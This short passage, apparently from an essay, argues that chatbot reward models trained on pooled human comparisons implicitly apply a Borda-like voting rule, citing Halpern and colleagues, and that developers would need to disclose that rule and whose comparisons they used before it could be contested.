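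Chatbots are harder to scrutinize in this way because a reward model trained on pooled comparisons has no list of jury seats for a critic to read. Halpern and colleagues explain that such training already applies a voting rule close to Borda count, whether or not the developers meant to choose one. Before anyone could contest that rule, the developers would have to state what it is and whose comparisons they used.
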